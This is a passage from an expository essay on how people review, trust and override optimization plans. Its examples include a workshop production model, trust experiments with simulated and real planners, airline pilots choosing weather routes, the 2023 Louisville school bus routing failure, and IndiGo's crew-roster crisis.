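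The workshop also has a choice of plans. It can make anywhere from 53 to 63 desks and still earn at least 3,528, which is within 2 percent of the best profit. To find this range, an analyst adds "profit of at least 3,528" as a constraint and runs the optimizer twice, first to minimize the number of desks and then to maximize it.

| Desks | Tables | Profit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 3,500 | 2.8% (outside the menu) |
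| 53 | 47 | 3,530 | 1.9% |
| 60 | 40 | 3,600 | none |
| 63 | 34 | 3,540 | 1.7% |

Only 20 of the workshop's 4,731 feasible plans come within 2 percent of the maximum profit, but they give the owner a fair amount of freedom. Showing her only the few most profitable plans would hide this, because the second-best plan, 59 desks and 41 tables, is barely different from the best. Someone has to decide which kinds of difference matter before a program can choose a useful set of alternatives.

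The tolerance also affects which plans the owner sees. The plan that keeps the promise of 50 tables loses 2.8 percent, so it would appear on a menu with a 3 percent tolerance but not on one with a 2 percent tolerance.

The manufacturer's planners also objected that the most profitable plan swung production between products from month to month, faster than plants and suppliers could adjust. They had always smoothed production by hand and considered it common sense, so nobody had written it down as an objective. The team had the optimizer first find the highest profit and then, among plans with nearly that profit, choose the one with the smallest monthly swings.

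Suppose the workshop made 55 desks and 45 tables last month. If profit comes strictly first, the optimizer still chooses 60 desks and 40 tables, because no other plan earns as much. If the owner will give up 1 percent of profit for stability, it chooses 57 desks and 43 tables. If she will give up 2 percent, it repeats last month's plan. Profit ranks ahead of stability in all three cases, and the plan changes only with the tolerance, the share of profit she will give up, contrary to DeJans's claim that "the order is the decision; the rest is bookkeeping".

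His team did let planners explore such settings by running the planning model overnight with many combinations of penalties, tolerances and demand targets. A planner could then see, for instance, whether lowering one target by 5 percent would allow a much better plan.

### Large gains with no comparison group

DeJans reports that over two years the system freed enough capacity for more than 40,000 extra finished units a year and raised profit by nearly $400 million. He describes the figures in an endnote as "aggregate and approximate", and it is unclear whether the profit figure is annual. DeJans is the only author, and Gurobi sells optimizers with conflict-set tools, although his affiliation in the article's biographical note is Amazon.

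There was no comparison group, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from these tools. Some of it may have come from changes in demand, or from putting everyone's numbers in one planning model. The account is better evidence that experienced planners will give up a rule or choose a different plan when they can see the cost, although DeJans chose which episodes to tell.

### School start times in San Francisco

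*Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* (2026) describes a better documented case, in which Delarue, Lian and Martin helped San Francisco's public school district choose new start times for all 133 of its schools. Start times affect the cost of buses, because one bus can serve several schools if they start at different times. They also affect when teenagers sleep and when parents can get to work.

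According to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue works, the project drew on a failure in Boston. The school committee there had unanimously approved an optimized schedule, but the district shelved it two weeks later because of intense protests. In San Francisco, the researchers aimed for schedules that were good enough. They used a simpler estimate of bus costs, so the optimizer could produce a schedule in tens of seconds, compared with 30 minutes in Boston. This gave them a few thousand good schedules. District staff could tick constraints in a spreadsheet and see the best schedules that met them, without asking the researchers for a new run.

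The district chose a schedule with three start times, which saved nearly $5.5 million a year on buses. The researchers concluded that better interactive tools are a wiser investment than faster algorithms, though their own tool depended on making the optimizer much faster.

A survey the following year, covering about 27,000 parents and staff, suggested that a majority approved of the changes. *Surprise?*, a student poster on the survey (Patel, 2023), gives average satisfaction as 3.26 out of 5. The average was 4.09 for families who got their first choice, 2.73 for those who got their second, and 1.84 for those who got their third. These answers seem to reflect what people received at least as much as how the district made its choice.

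The contrast with Boston is also weaker evidence than it looks, because San Francisco might have succeeded with a less interactive tool. A new state law required later start times, so the district had to change its schedule. Its schools were teaching online during the pandemic, which let it plan a new schedule from scratch.

*Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) reports a controlled comparison on a smaller version of the problem, with ten schools and 59,049 possible schedules. Language models played the stakeholders, such as a principal worried about early starts. Each had a hidden formula for scoring schedules but described its preferences in ordinary language to an AI agent that could run an optimizer. Across nearly 3,500 conversations, the agent found the stakeholder's best schedule 65 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent after a single exchange.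 The gap appeared even though the stakeholders tried to give all the relevant information at the start.

This supports showing people a plan and letting them react. But a simulated principal has fixed preferences from the start, so there is always a right answer to find. Real principals may still be working out what they want, which could make conversation more valuable or could let the agent steer them, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

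### Trying to beat the plan by hand

Being able to change a plan can also help people judge how good the optimizer is. *Increasing User Trust in Optimisation through Feedback and Interaction* (Liu, Marriott and colleagues, 2022) tested this with routes for electricians visiting up to 15 customers. The researchers secretly made the optimizer either "good," returning the best routes found in advance, or "poor," returning routes 30 percent longer.

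In the first study, 28 people rated both optimizers, with and without an animation of the search. The animation showed successive plans and a line falling as the total distance shrank. It raised trust in the poor optimizer significantly, but not in the good one. Thirteen of the 28 trusted the poor optimizer more than the good one when they saw the animation, compared with five when they didn't. One participant said the line was "clearly dropping down", and took this as a sign that the optimizer was working properly. But Liu and colleagues had scaled the charts so that the line fell at a similar slope for both optimizers, so its steepness did not show which was better.

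The second study split 30 people into three groups of ten and added a medium optimizer whose routes were 15 percent longer than the best. One group could only look at the plans. Another could drag customers to a different time or electrician and see the new distance. The third could also press a button to find the best order for one electrician's visits. Half of the group that could only look trusted the medium optimizer more than the good one, while nobody in the group with the button did.

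People who edited the routes learned something, because they often found improvements. With dragging alone, they improved an average of 2.4 of the medium optimizer's six plans and none of the good optimizer's. But all six medium plans were 15 percent too long, and people failed to improve more than half of them. Failing to beat a plan by hand is therefore weak evidence that it is good, particularly for a route with 150 stops.

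The groups were small, most participants were in their twenties, and they faced no consequences for trusting a bad plan. The task also had a single clear objective, and Liu and colleagues expect editing to help less when people have to balance several, as the planners at DeJans's manufacturer did.

### Adding constraints until the model agrees

All these tools let people change the planning model or choose among its plans, so they can also be used to get the answer people already wanted. The manufacturer's planners first accepted the optimizer on condition that it respected every existing rule and confirmed what they believed. DeJans warns that people who reject a model rarely say so, but instead say it doesn't capture their situation and "add constraints until it agrees with them".

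Suppose the workshop's owner has no promise to keep and makes 50 desks and 50 tables out of habit. If she adds "at least 50 tables" to the planning model, her usual plan becomes optimal. The optimizer can supply a valid certificate that no feasible plan earns more than 3,500. Her habit now looks like a mathematical result, and a reviewer who sees only the plan and its certificate has no reason to question it.

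A company can't solve this by refusing new constraints. UPS's first routes left out things that mattered, and anyone who said so would have sounded just like a planner defending a habit. Past plans can sometimes help distinguish a real requirement from a habit. If the workshop has often made 45 tables without trouble, "at least 50" is probably not a real requirement, unless something has changed.

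Showing planners the price of each constraint also helps. DeJans says that planners added constraints more carefully once they had seen the prices of the old ones, but he doesn't report how many they added or removed. Prices help less when constraints overlap, because adding a second version of a constraint can make both appear to have a price of zero.

A planner who can openly choose the third-best plan from a menu of plans, at a cost of 0.3 percent, has less reason to invent a constraint that makes it the best. The company can then record the choice and its cost, which is worth doing because ten such concessions would together cost about 3 percent.

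## How explanations change a reviewer's judgement

Companies often explain an optimizer's plans in the hope that people will accept more of them. Researchers call the share of recommendations that people carry out as given "adherence". Adherence is easy to measure, but raising it helps only if the extra plans people accept are good.

Suppose two reviewers see the same 100 plans, 10 of which are bad. Rejecting a good plan counts as a loss of 1, for the work of replacing it, and accepting a bad plan counts as a loss of 10.

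| Reviewer | Good plans rejected (of 90) | Bad plans accepted (of 10) | Total accepted | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 8 | 93 | 85 |
| B | 10 | 2 | 82 | 30 |
| Someone who accepts everything | 0 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Someone who rejects everything | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 |

Reviewer A has higher adherence than Reviewer B, but A's errors cost nearly three times as much. A does little better than someone who rejects every plan without reading it.

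The comparison depends on how common bad plans are. If all 100 plans were good and each reviewer rejected good plans at the same rate as before, A would reject about 6 and B about 11, so A would be the better reviewer. With these costs, A is better if fewer than about 1 percent of plans are bad. An experiment with only good recommendations therefore favours whoever accepts the most, and it can't show who would notice a bad one.

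### Three weeks of sales

*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) compares two algorithms at a large fashion company. Brown's article from MIT's business school, *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, identifies the company as Tapestry, which at the time owned Coach, Kate Spade and Stuart Weitzman. Tapestry's allocators decide how many of each product to send to each store, usually with little certainty about what will sell.

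For half of the decisions, the recommendation came from a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, it came from a machine learning model that used 16 weeks of sales along with information such as promotions and holidays. Allocators could follow how the average worked, but not how the model did. Both algorithms made recommendations that conflicted with the allocators' first judgements.

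The allocators accepted the machine learning model's recommendations more often and got better results with them, and not only because it was the better algorithm. According to Brown, where the two algorithms performed about equally well, overruling the one based on an average led to more stockouts, fewer items sold and lower revenue.

DeStefano and colleagues held 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made allocation decisions, to find out why people overruled the recommendations. They call one cause "overconfident troubleshooting". When the average gave a surprising number, allocators looked for the reason, made up a story that connected the sales figures to the recommendation, and overruled the recommendation because of that story.

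Suppose a store sold 12, 12 and 3 of a certain bag in the last three weeks. With equal weights, the average is 9. An allocator who remembers a snowstorm in the third week might send 12 instead, and she may well be right. But if the third week's sales had been 21, she could probably have explained that too, and the calculation gives her no way to check which of her explanations are true. The machine learning model gives her only a number, so she has less information from which to construct an explanation.

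The other cause was that the allocators knew their colleagues had helped to develop and test the machine learning model. DeStefano and colleagues call this "social proofing the algorithm". People who are unsure what to do take guidance from others they expect to know more, and here those others were peers with the same knowledge and experience of the job. The researchers attribute the higher acceptance to the two causes together.

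The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of seeing how an algorithm works, because the machine learning model was also more complex, used more data, and had the support of the allocators' colleagues. An allocator who knew that the average ignored holidays had a sensible reason to doubt it in December. Overruling it lowered sales on average, but some overrides may still have been right.

Colleagues' involvement is a reasonable ground for trusting an algorithm, because someone who has tested it knows things about it that a newcomer doesn't. This is similar to the validation period Fisher described, after which companies accept a routing program as a black box. But a colleague's approval concerns the algorithm in general, so it can raise adherence without making anyone better at noticing when a particular recommendation is wrong.

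### When the method looks too simple

At Tapestry, the algorithm that people could understand was also the simpler one. Another research team separated these two properties. They had built a tool that recommends which spare parts a large equipment manufacturer should keep in stock. The manufacturer showed its planners how the algorithm worked, expecting them to follow it more closely. Planners in more than 80 of its country organizations now use the tool and say they like seeing how it works, but nobody knew whether this affected their decisions.

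The researchers first surveyed 450 undergraduates in an operations management class. About 94 percent said they would want an algorithm's advice on a managerial task, and about as many wanted to know how the algorithm worked. The students then chose which spare parts to stock from 15 different sets, given the demand for each part, its weight, and a limit on total weight. All received the same advice, but only half learned how the algorithm had produced it, and that half followed the advice less often.

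The algorithm ranked parts by demand per unit of weight and took them in that order as long as they fitted. Here is an example with three parts.

| Part | Demand | Weight | Demand per unit of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump | 60 | 6 | 10 |
| Valve | 36 | 4 | 9 |
| Motor | 40 | 5 | 8 |

With a weight limit of 10, the rule picks the pump and the valve, which meet a demand of 96, and no other choice does better. With a limit of 9, the rule picks the pump, which leaves no room for anything else and meets a demand of 60. The valve and the motor together would have met 76.

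A student who learned the rule could therefore correctly work out that it sometimes fails, but the researchers had chosen sets in which its advice was always optimal. Knowing the method gave students good reason to doubt it in general, but to tell whether it had failed on the set in front of them, they would still have had to look for a better selection.

The researchers then ran a larger experiment online. Participants forecast the demand for ten products, each from a chart of the past ten periods. After writing down their forecasts, they saw an algorithm's forecasts and could revise their own. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

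weight on advice = (final forecast − first forecast) ÷ (advice − first forecast)

Someone who first forecast 900, saw advice of 1,000 and settled on 950 gave the advice a weight of 50 percent.

All participants saw the same ten recommendations. Some learned only that an algorithm had made them. Others learned that it was the average of the past ten periods, and others that it was a neural network, whose calculations they received in full. (The researchers had trained a network that gave the same answers as the average.)

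| What people learned about the algorithm | Forecasts where they ignored the advice | Forecasts where they adopted it fully |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23% | 19% |
| It takes an average | 42% | 17% |
| It is a neural network | 20% | 28% |

People who learned nothing about the algorithm gave its advice an average weight of 49 percent, while those who learned that it calculated an average gave it 37 percent. The second group's final forecasts also had errors 21 percent larger. People who learned about the neural network gave the advice more weight than those who learned nothing, but their forecasts were not significantly more accurate.

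Participants also rated whether the algorithm was too simple or too complex for the task. Those who thought it too simple gave its advice less weight, while those who thought it too complex used the advice about as much as those who found the algorithm about right. So an explanation put people off when it made the algorithm look crude, but not when they couldn't fully follow it. However, participants gave these ratings after making their forecasts, so some may have justified ignoring the algorithm by calling it too simple.

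The participants' doubts were more reasonable than the results suggest. Nobody had told them that demand fluctuated around a constant level, and if it had been growing, an average of past demand would have been too low. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants at the start that the level was constant. The groups then gave the advice similar weight, and their errors did not differ significantly. Participants who thought the algorithm too simple still gave it less weight.

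This suggests that people need to know both how a simple method works and why it suits the problem. For the spare parts, a useful explanation would cover when the ranking rule fails and whether it fails for the present set of parts.

### A route between two thunderstorms

People did not have to catch bad advice in any of these experiments, but they did in Layton, Smith and McCoy's *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (1994). The researchers gave 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, four flights that had run into bad weather and asked what the aircraft should do. Each pilot used one of three versions of a planning program.

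Ten pilots had to sketch their own routes on a map, and the computer then calculated the fuel, arrival times and best altitudes. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. The last ten had all these tools, and the computer also suggested a route as soon as the flight appeared on the screen.

The third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, was set up so that the computer could give bad advice. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain, and on its strictest settings it recommended an eastern route between two large, severe thunderstorms. Summer storms in Texas are volatile and these two could have merged, so a western route was more sensible.

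| What the program did | Second flight: chose the slower way round the storm | Third flight: chose the route between the storms |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the pilot's own sketch | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Also found a route on request | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Also suggested a route at once | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The result for the third flight is less certain than it looks. Layton and colleagues give no significance test for it, and a gap as large as the one between 1 and 4 pilots out of 10 would arise by chance about 30 percent of the time. The researchers also recorded what the pilots looked at and said as they worked, and this evidence makes an effect more believable.

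The pilots who saw an immediate suggestion still considered alternatives. On the third flight, nine of the ten worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five of those who had to sketch and three of those who could ask for a route. Several rejected the western route solely because the forecast showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the flight. They then went back to the computer's eastern route without examining its weaknesses. One said afterwards he would prefer the western route to the one he had just chosen.

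So the suggestion became the standard that alternatives had to beat, and one flaw was enough to rule an alternative out. A reviewer who can show that they considered other plans may still have judged the optimizer's plan more leniently.

On the first flight, the computer's suggestion was reasonable, and 18 of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer took it. Only two of the ten who had to sketch chose the same route, and six stayed further north of the storm. Layton and colleagues attribute the difference to sketching. A pilot sketching a northern route had to zoom in, choose each leg, and at one point decide whether to turn south towards the destination. The map then showed how close that turn came to the forecast storm, so pilots wondered what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Pilots who received a finished route mostly looked at it on the national map, where it seemed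 fine.

The researchers also missed this. They had predicted that automatic suggestions could make pilots think less about uncertainty, but did not realize this applied to their own first flight until they saw the results.

Pilots left to plan alone also made poor choices. On the second flight, four of the ten who had to sketch their own route chose a southern one, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3 percent more fuel. Three of the pilots in that group had not looked at the winds. On the third flight, one pilot sketched a route around the storm that used 24 percent more fuel than the sensible western one. Another came up with the dangerous eastern route himself, choosing each leg without considering the whole route.

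*Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) reports results from the 30 pilots and from 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. The paper concludes that a suggestion that comes early in a person's thinking can influence how they read the situation and judge the alternatives. Keeping a person involved is the usual safeguard against software that fails in unforeseen situations, but it is weaker when the software has already shaped what the person looks at.

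Layton and colleagues suggest that the computer show the best route in each direction, such as north and south of a storm, so that the pilot has to look at the weather to choose between them. They also suggest that it warn the pilot when a route passes close to a developing storm. They did not test either idea, and they caution that pilots might fixate on the routes offered and miss a better one.

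### Understanding the schedule or the algorithm

Factory schedulers are in a similar position to the pilots, because a common proposal is to have software build the schedule and people revise it when something changes. Cegarra and Hoc (2008), in *The role of algorithm and result comprehensibility of automated scheduling on complacency*, studied what helps people do this well. They use "complacency" to mean that even experts who know a machine's limits may adopt its proposals without questioning them.

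A schedule that is easy to understand is different from an algorithm that is easy to understand. A schedule is easy to understand if it presents information the way a scheduler expects. For instance, if it lists each table's jobs in the order they happen, a scheduler can see at once if it puts varnishing before sanding.

Cegarra and Hoc found that people needed schedules they could understand to perform well and avoid complacency. Trying to understand the algorithm took so much effort that they performed poorly. This fits the flight experiment, where the pilots who thought most about the uncertain forecast had looked closely at a particular stretch of the route without learning anything about how the computer searched.

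*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, by Goldstein, Hofman and colleagues, tested more directly whether seeing how a machine learning model works helps people catch its errors. People who could see the model's workings did not follow its predictions more closely, and they were worse at catching its large mistakes. One possible reason is that following a calculation takes attention away from asking whether the answer makes sense.

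This result also shows that people can become more sceptical without becoming better at telling good recommendations from bad ones, and some explanations seem to make them worse at it. So even if learning the method makes people reject more good advice, as in the spare-parts experiment, it may not make them reject more bad advice, as reviewer B does.

An explanation can change a reviewer's judgement only if the reviewer reads it. A 2025 working paper by Alex Chan looks at people who avoid explanations that are available to them. Harvard D3, a research institute, discusses the paper and warns that companies may offer explanation features that go unused. A company that measures the effect of an explanation should therefore record who opened it.

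### Why the studies seem to disagree

At Tapestry and in the forecasting experiment, people relied too little on the software, while some pilots on the Texas flight relied on it too much. The main reason for the difference is the quality of the advice they received. The students and forecasters saw only sound recommendations, so every rejection counted as an error or made one more likely. Tapestry's allocators received their recommendations during ordinary business, and following them was better on average. On the Texas flight, the computer's first suggestion was bad, so accepting it was a mistake.

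Given the Tapestry results, a company could sensibly hide how its optimizer works if nearly all the plans were good and a bad one did little damage. But the Tapestry experiment measured sales across many small decisions, where sending three bags too many to one store hardly matters. It didn't test what would happen if the software made one disastrous recommendation among a thousand good ones, and people might be especially likely to stop questioning the recommendations of an uninterpretable model that respected colleagues support.

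The studies also differ in whether people formed a view before seeing the advice. The forecasters had to write down a number first, and the allocators had made initial judgements. Both groups may have rejected good advice because they had a view to defend. The pilots who received an immediate suggestion had not yet formed a view, and several judged the alternatives by comparing them with the computer's route.

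The flight experiment doesn't quite test whether reviewers should always form a view first. The pilots who had to sketch never saw a suggested route, so we don't know whether they would have kept their own plans or given them up if the eastern route had then appeared. To settle this, an experiment would have to give people both good and bad recommendations, before or after they had formed a view, with and without an explanation.

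A dispatcher can't plan 150 stops by hand each morning before looking at the optimizer's route, but could write down beforehand which customers must come early, which streets will be blocked, and what would make a route unacceptable, then check those parts of the plan closely. Sketching seems to have helped the pilots because it made them look at the difficult part of the route. Writing this list could do the same for the dispatcher, who would still have the optimizer's help in finding a good route.

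A company can measure whether this works for its own reviewers by mixing a few plans with known faults into the ones they review, and stopping any they approve before they are carried out. If each reviewer in the opening example received ten of these plans, A would accept about eight and B about two, although A's higher adherence would have made A look like the better reviewer. For a workshop, a plan that satisfies every written constraint but makes only 40 of the 50 tables the owner has promised would be a better test than one that uses too much wood, because a feasibility checker already catches excess wood use.

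## Approving a plan for use: the Louisville school buses

Noticing a fault in a plan helps only if someone fixes the plan or stops it. In the summer of 2023, principals, bus coordinators and parents in Louisville, Kentucky, found many faults in new bus routes that a company had designed by computer. The school district used the routes anyway. On August 9, the first day of school, 68 percent of the morning arrivals with GPS data were late. The local television station WDRB reports that some students didn't get home until nearly 10 p.m. and that the district then cancelled school for a week.

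The school board hired a consulting firm, Prismatic Services, to find out what had gone wrong. The firm's audit, *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities*, came out in March 2024 and draws on 101 interviews, a survey of principals, internal documents and GPS data. The district and AlphaRoute, the company that designed the routes, each dispute parts of it.

### Too many buses for the drivers

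Jefferson County Public Schools, the district that covers Louisville, has about 93,000 students. It had been short of bus drivers for years when it hired AlphaRoute in June 2021 to redesign its school start times and bus routes. At the time, schools started in two waves, and drivers usually made two runs each morning. With three waves an hour apart, one bus could serve three schools in turn, so the district would need fewer buses.

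The district was also letting students in western Louisville choose a school near home, while current students could stay at their schools. Staff expected this change alone to require 100 to 125 more routes. The district had 731 routes at the end of the previous school year, and AlphaRoute's July 2023 plan used 567 buses.

Even 567 buses were more than the district had drivers for. Since November 2022, staff had expected to start the year with about 550 drivers, and some drivers are always absent. Jefferson County Public Schools later reported, in a request for help with routing, that it had 556 drivers, of whom 504 were available each day. At that rate, the district would need about 626 drivers to run 567 buses. Comparing the number of buses with the number of drivers would have revealed the problem, but Prismatic found no sign that staff had given the board their estimate of 550 drivers.

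### Answers with question marks

AlphaRoute asked the district for its objectives, constraints and policies in a spreadsheet. The district's stated objective was to increase efficiency in order to improve students' experience, for example with later starts for teenagers, less crowded buses and shorter rides. AlphaRoute's notes begin with "reduce bus count" and mention start times, but not crowding or ride length.

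Three of the district's answers ended in question marks. Prismatic thinks the employee who filled in the sheet probably didn't know what figures the district was using. AlphaRoute then noted its own values in the same spreadsheet.

| Question | District's answer | AlphaRoute's value |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per stop | "60?" | 30 |
| Seconds for each student getting on or off | "10?" | 5 |
| Minutes a bus should arrive before the opening bell | "15-20?" | 5 |
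| Minutes a bus waits at a school before its next run | "probably 5-10" | 5 |
| Minutes a bus should arrive before dismissal | 15–20 "is ideal" | 0 |
| Longest ride | 60 minutes had been the target, since extended | 70 minutes, or 90 for magnet schools |

All these changes make it easier to cover the schools with fewer buses. (AlphaRoute also made two changes in the other direction, by lowering the most students a bus could carry from 66 to 60 for middle schools and from 66 to 55 for high schools.)

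Suppose a bus makes 15 stops and picks up 50 students. By the district's figures, this takes 15 × 60 + 50 × 10 = 1,400 seconds, or about 23 minutes. By AlphaRoute's figures, it takes 15 × 30 + 50 × 5 = 700 seconds, or about 12 minutes. If the district's guesses were right, a bus on AlphaRoute's schedule would be nearly 12 minutes behind after one such run, more than the planned five-minute margin before the bell. After three runs with no spare time between them, it would be 35 minutes behind.

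Most buses did have to make that many runs. According to district data from January 2024, 382 of 554 buses made at least three runs in the morning. In the afternoon, 324 of 564 made at least four.

Prismatic does not report timing any stops, so it is unclear whose figures were more accurate. The district also planned for every student eligible for a bus, and many of them never ride, so buses would often have had fewer students to load. Someone could have settled the matter by timing stops for a few mornings. A feasibility checker would have used the same 30 seconds as the optimizer, so it could not have shown whether that figure was right.

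The district seems to have accepted the shorter times by the start of school. Later that August, reporters from Louisville Public Media (2023) drove one of the routes, which had about 50 stops. The district told them to allow 30 seconds per stop and three seconds per student, even less than the five seconds in AlphaRoute's notes.

Prismatic considers a different number the most harmful. The district had allowed buses to drop students off up to 40 minutes before school and collect them up to 40 minutes after. Some staff believed they had told AlphaRoute to use this only in exceptional cases, but AlphaRoute used it widely. The superintendent, Marty Pollio, spoke of it as an ordinary rule. WDRB quotes him as saying that for many buses "40 minutes was the window we gave AlphaRoute".

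An optimizer uses whatever a constraint allows if that improves the objective, so the new 40-minute limit, though lower than the old limit of 55, could still produce many long waits. If the district wanted long waits to be rare, it needed to limit their number or penalize each one.

### What AlphaRoute did not send

In January 2023, AlphaRoute told the district that it had a solution with about 570 buses, "longer walking distances" and "longer time on bus for students". It attached a list of start times and charts of how many buses would be on the road at each time of day. The district did not receive:

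- the number of buses each school would need
- how many students would walk further, and how far
- how many students would have longer rides, and how long
- the total route time for each bus, which determines the driver's hours
- evidence that the routes followed the values in the spreadsheet

The board approved the new start times in March, before anyone had finished the routes. But the start times would work only if buses could get from one school to the next in time.

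In early summer, the district sent AlphaRoute stop changes for about 17,000 students. It received no written confirmation that AlphaRoute had made the changes, and did not check thoroughly for itself. In July, AlphaRoute supplied the routes as raw data files and in its own software, again without summary figures. Staff said they didn't have time to check every run.

But rather than read every run, they could have used a short program to search the files for the longest rides, the latest arrivals and the students without a stop. Prismatic suggests that the district's IT department could have helped analyse the options, but nobody had involved it in the planning.

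The district normally finished its routes by July 1 and spent the rest of the month on late changes. In 2023 it received the final routes around July 17, 23 days before school opened. AlphaRoute's chief executive, John Hanlon, told Louisville Public Media (2024) that in May the company had delivered what it intended as the final plan, and that the district then asked for another with new student data. Emails show that the district sent data on June 13 for what it called the "final scenario". But according to Prismatic, the May files were incomplete, and AlphaRoute had shared them so that staff could look at where the stops were placed. AlphaRoute told the auditors that it had meant the July routes to be only "about 80% complete".

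### Seventy schools with late buses

The people who ran the buses had little part in the planning. The transportation director asked to join the planning team months before school opened, and the district refused. Staff told Prismatic that the district left the department out because the director was fairly new and had other problems to deal with, and because some thought the department's specialists lacked experience or would not be objective.

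The coordinators, who manage the buses at each depot, had access to AlphaRoute's software in the spring but were told to wait until the routes were ready. When they saw the finished routes in July, they quickly found problems. They worked 35 days in a row to try to fix them.

Prismatic's examples of bad routes include stops that students could reach only by crossing a large road with no crosswalk, and directions that sent a bus into Indiana and back. The new route sheets ran to more than 30 pages, up from about 12. They left out directions from the depot to the first stop and from each school to the next run, although many drivers would be in unfamiliar areas. Drivers got no more practice time than usual.

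In Prismatic's survey, 77 percent of principals said they had "many concerns" when they first saw the routes. Most did not see the routes until August. Principals entered their concerns in a shared spreadsheet, but those Prismatic interviewed felt that nobody was listening. When one school pointed out that some of its buses would arrive more than an hour after dismissal, the central office replied, in effect, "let's see what happens on the first day of school".

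The survey took place months after the failure, so hindsight may have sharpened some memories. But several days before school opened, the district's leaders had a written list of more than 70 schools where they expected buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late. Prismatic found no backup plan for late deliveries from contractors, and the district had only the usual number of people answering its phone line on the first day.

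### The first day

GPS recorded 1,854 morning arrivals at schools on August 9, and 1,259 of these came after the bell. The buses got later as the morning went on.

| School start time | Late arrivals | Share late |
|---|---|---|
| 7:40 | 243 of 545 | 45% |
| 8:40 | 477 of 643 | 74% |
| 9:40 | 367 of 440 | 83% |

Delays carrying over from early runs to later ones would explain this. But nearly half of the arrivals at the earliest schools, which the first runs serve, were late too. Some of these records may be wrong, because the district had not set up its GPS software properly and some depots are close to schools.

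In the afternoon, 57 percent of buses arrived after dismissal, and 16 percent arrived more than 45 minutes after it. Many of these late buses were following the plan, which allowed them to arrive up to 40 minutes after dismissal.

Unfamiliar routes and first-day confusion can explain only part of the failure, because the problems continued. In December, more than a third of principals at schools in the two later waves said their last morning bus came over 30 minutes after school started. According to a second report by Prismatic Services, only 26 percent of parents were satisfied with the buses that year, down from 48 percent the year before.

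### Five thousand extra stops

A few days after the failure, AlphaRoute announced that it had found about 5,000 stops in the system that were not in its July plan, half in the morning and half in the afternoon. District staff had added them. On some routes, nobody had updated the travel times or adjusted the bus's later runs.

This could easily have made a workable schedule unworkable. Spread over 567 buses, 2,500 extra morning stops come to more than four per bus. If each takes two minutes, including the detour, the average bus falls nearly nine minutes behind by the end of the morning. Some buses would have had many more than four. (The workshop's plan is just as easy to break. Adding one table to 60 desks and 40 tables exceeds both the assembly limit and the wood limit.)

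Staff had poor tools for making these changes. They estimated the added time with Google Maps or Waze, one stop at a time. AlphaRoute had given most buses different runs in the morning and afternoon, which the district had allowed in order to save buses. A coordinator who added a morning stop for a student often could not easily find out which depot ran the student's afternoon bus.

Prismatic accepts that staff added the stops but argues that many of them repaired faults in AlphaRoute's plan.

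| Reason for adding stops | Prismatic's estimate |
|---|---|
| Students staying at their old schools had no stop | 3,000 |
| Students had only a morning or only an afternoon stop | 1,250 |
| Stops at daycare and after-school programs were missing | 298 |
| Two schools were almost entirely missing | 200 |
| Students would have had to cross the road | 200 |
| Buses were too full | 70 |

These figures add up to 5,018, almost exactly the number of stops added, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Prismatic says neither the district nor AlphaRoute could tell it how many stops staff had added for each reason. Its largest figure assumes that 1,500 students each needed their own new stop in the morning and another in the afternoon, although neighbours often share a stop.

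Hanlon called the finding about the two missing schools "100% untrue". He said AlphaRoute had built complete routes for every school and that fewer than 100 students lacked a morning or afternoon stop. AlphaRoute later sent the board a 16-page response accusing Prismatic of a conflict of interest, because Prismatic also advises school districts on routes and start times (Louisville Public Media, *JCPS busing contractor disputes audit findings in report sent to school board*, 2024). Prismatic answered that it sells neither algorithms nor routing software and had disclosed its advisory work in its bid. The concern is still reasonable, since several board members were interested in hiring Prismatic to help with the next year's routes.

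In its 20-page reply, the district agreed with all but one of the recommendations, according to Louisville Public Media's *Pollio, top JCPS staff send board a formal response to transportation audit* (2024). The exception was a recommendation to name a manager for each outside contract, which the district said it already did. The district objected mainly to what the lead auditor, Tatia Prieto, had told the board. For example, it denied that staff had ignored Prismatic's early advice, and said they had been working on new routes since August 2023.

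AlphaRoute and Prismatic could both be right about the stops. If students had no way to get to school, staff had to add stops for them, and the new stops could still have made the buses late. Anyone with the July files and a list of eligible students could have settled how many had no stop by counting them, and the best time to do so was before the district accepted the routes.

### An airline with too little slack

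IndiGo, an Indian airline with over 60 percent of the market (Dinakaran, 2026, *One airline, nationwide disruption*), ran into trouble after a rule change it had known about in advance. In November 2025, India's aviation regulator finished introducing rules that gave pilots more weekly rest and reduced how much they could fly at night. The airline had assured the government that it would comply and was ready for its winter schedule, according to a ministerial statement in India's parliamentary records.

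IndiGo cancelled 2,507 flights and delayed 1,852 between December 3 and 5 (News On AIR, *DGCA imposes over Rs 22 crore fine on IndiGo Airlines*, 2026). The government counted 5,689 cancellations for the whole month (Free Press Journal, 2026).

The regulator's inquiry listed "over-optimisation of operations" among the main causes. It found that the airline had focused on getting as much use as possible out of its crews and aircraft, which led to rosters with long duty periods and "minimal recovery margins", as quoted in Deccan Herald. The inquiry also blamed poor preparation for the new rules and weak management. The Pioneer's *Aviation regulator DGCA enhances monitoring of airlines to ensure compliance with norms* adds deficiencies in software support to these causes.

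A small example shows why slack matters. Suppose an airline has 100 crews that can each work five duties a week, or 500 in total. A schedule that needs 490 duties is feasible and brings in more money than one that needs 460, so an optimizer that maximizes revenue will choose it. If a new rest rule then lowers the average to 4.8 duties per crew, the airline can cover only 480. The larger schedule is ten duties short every week, even if nobody is ill, while the smaller one still has 20 to spare.

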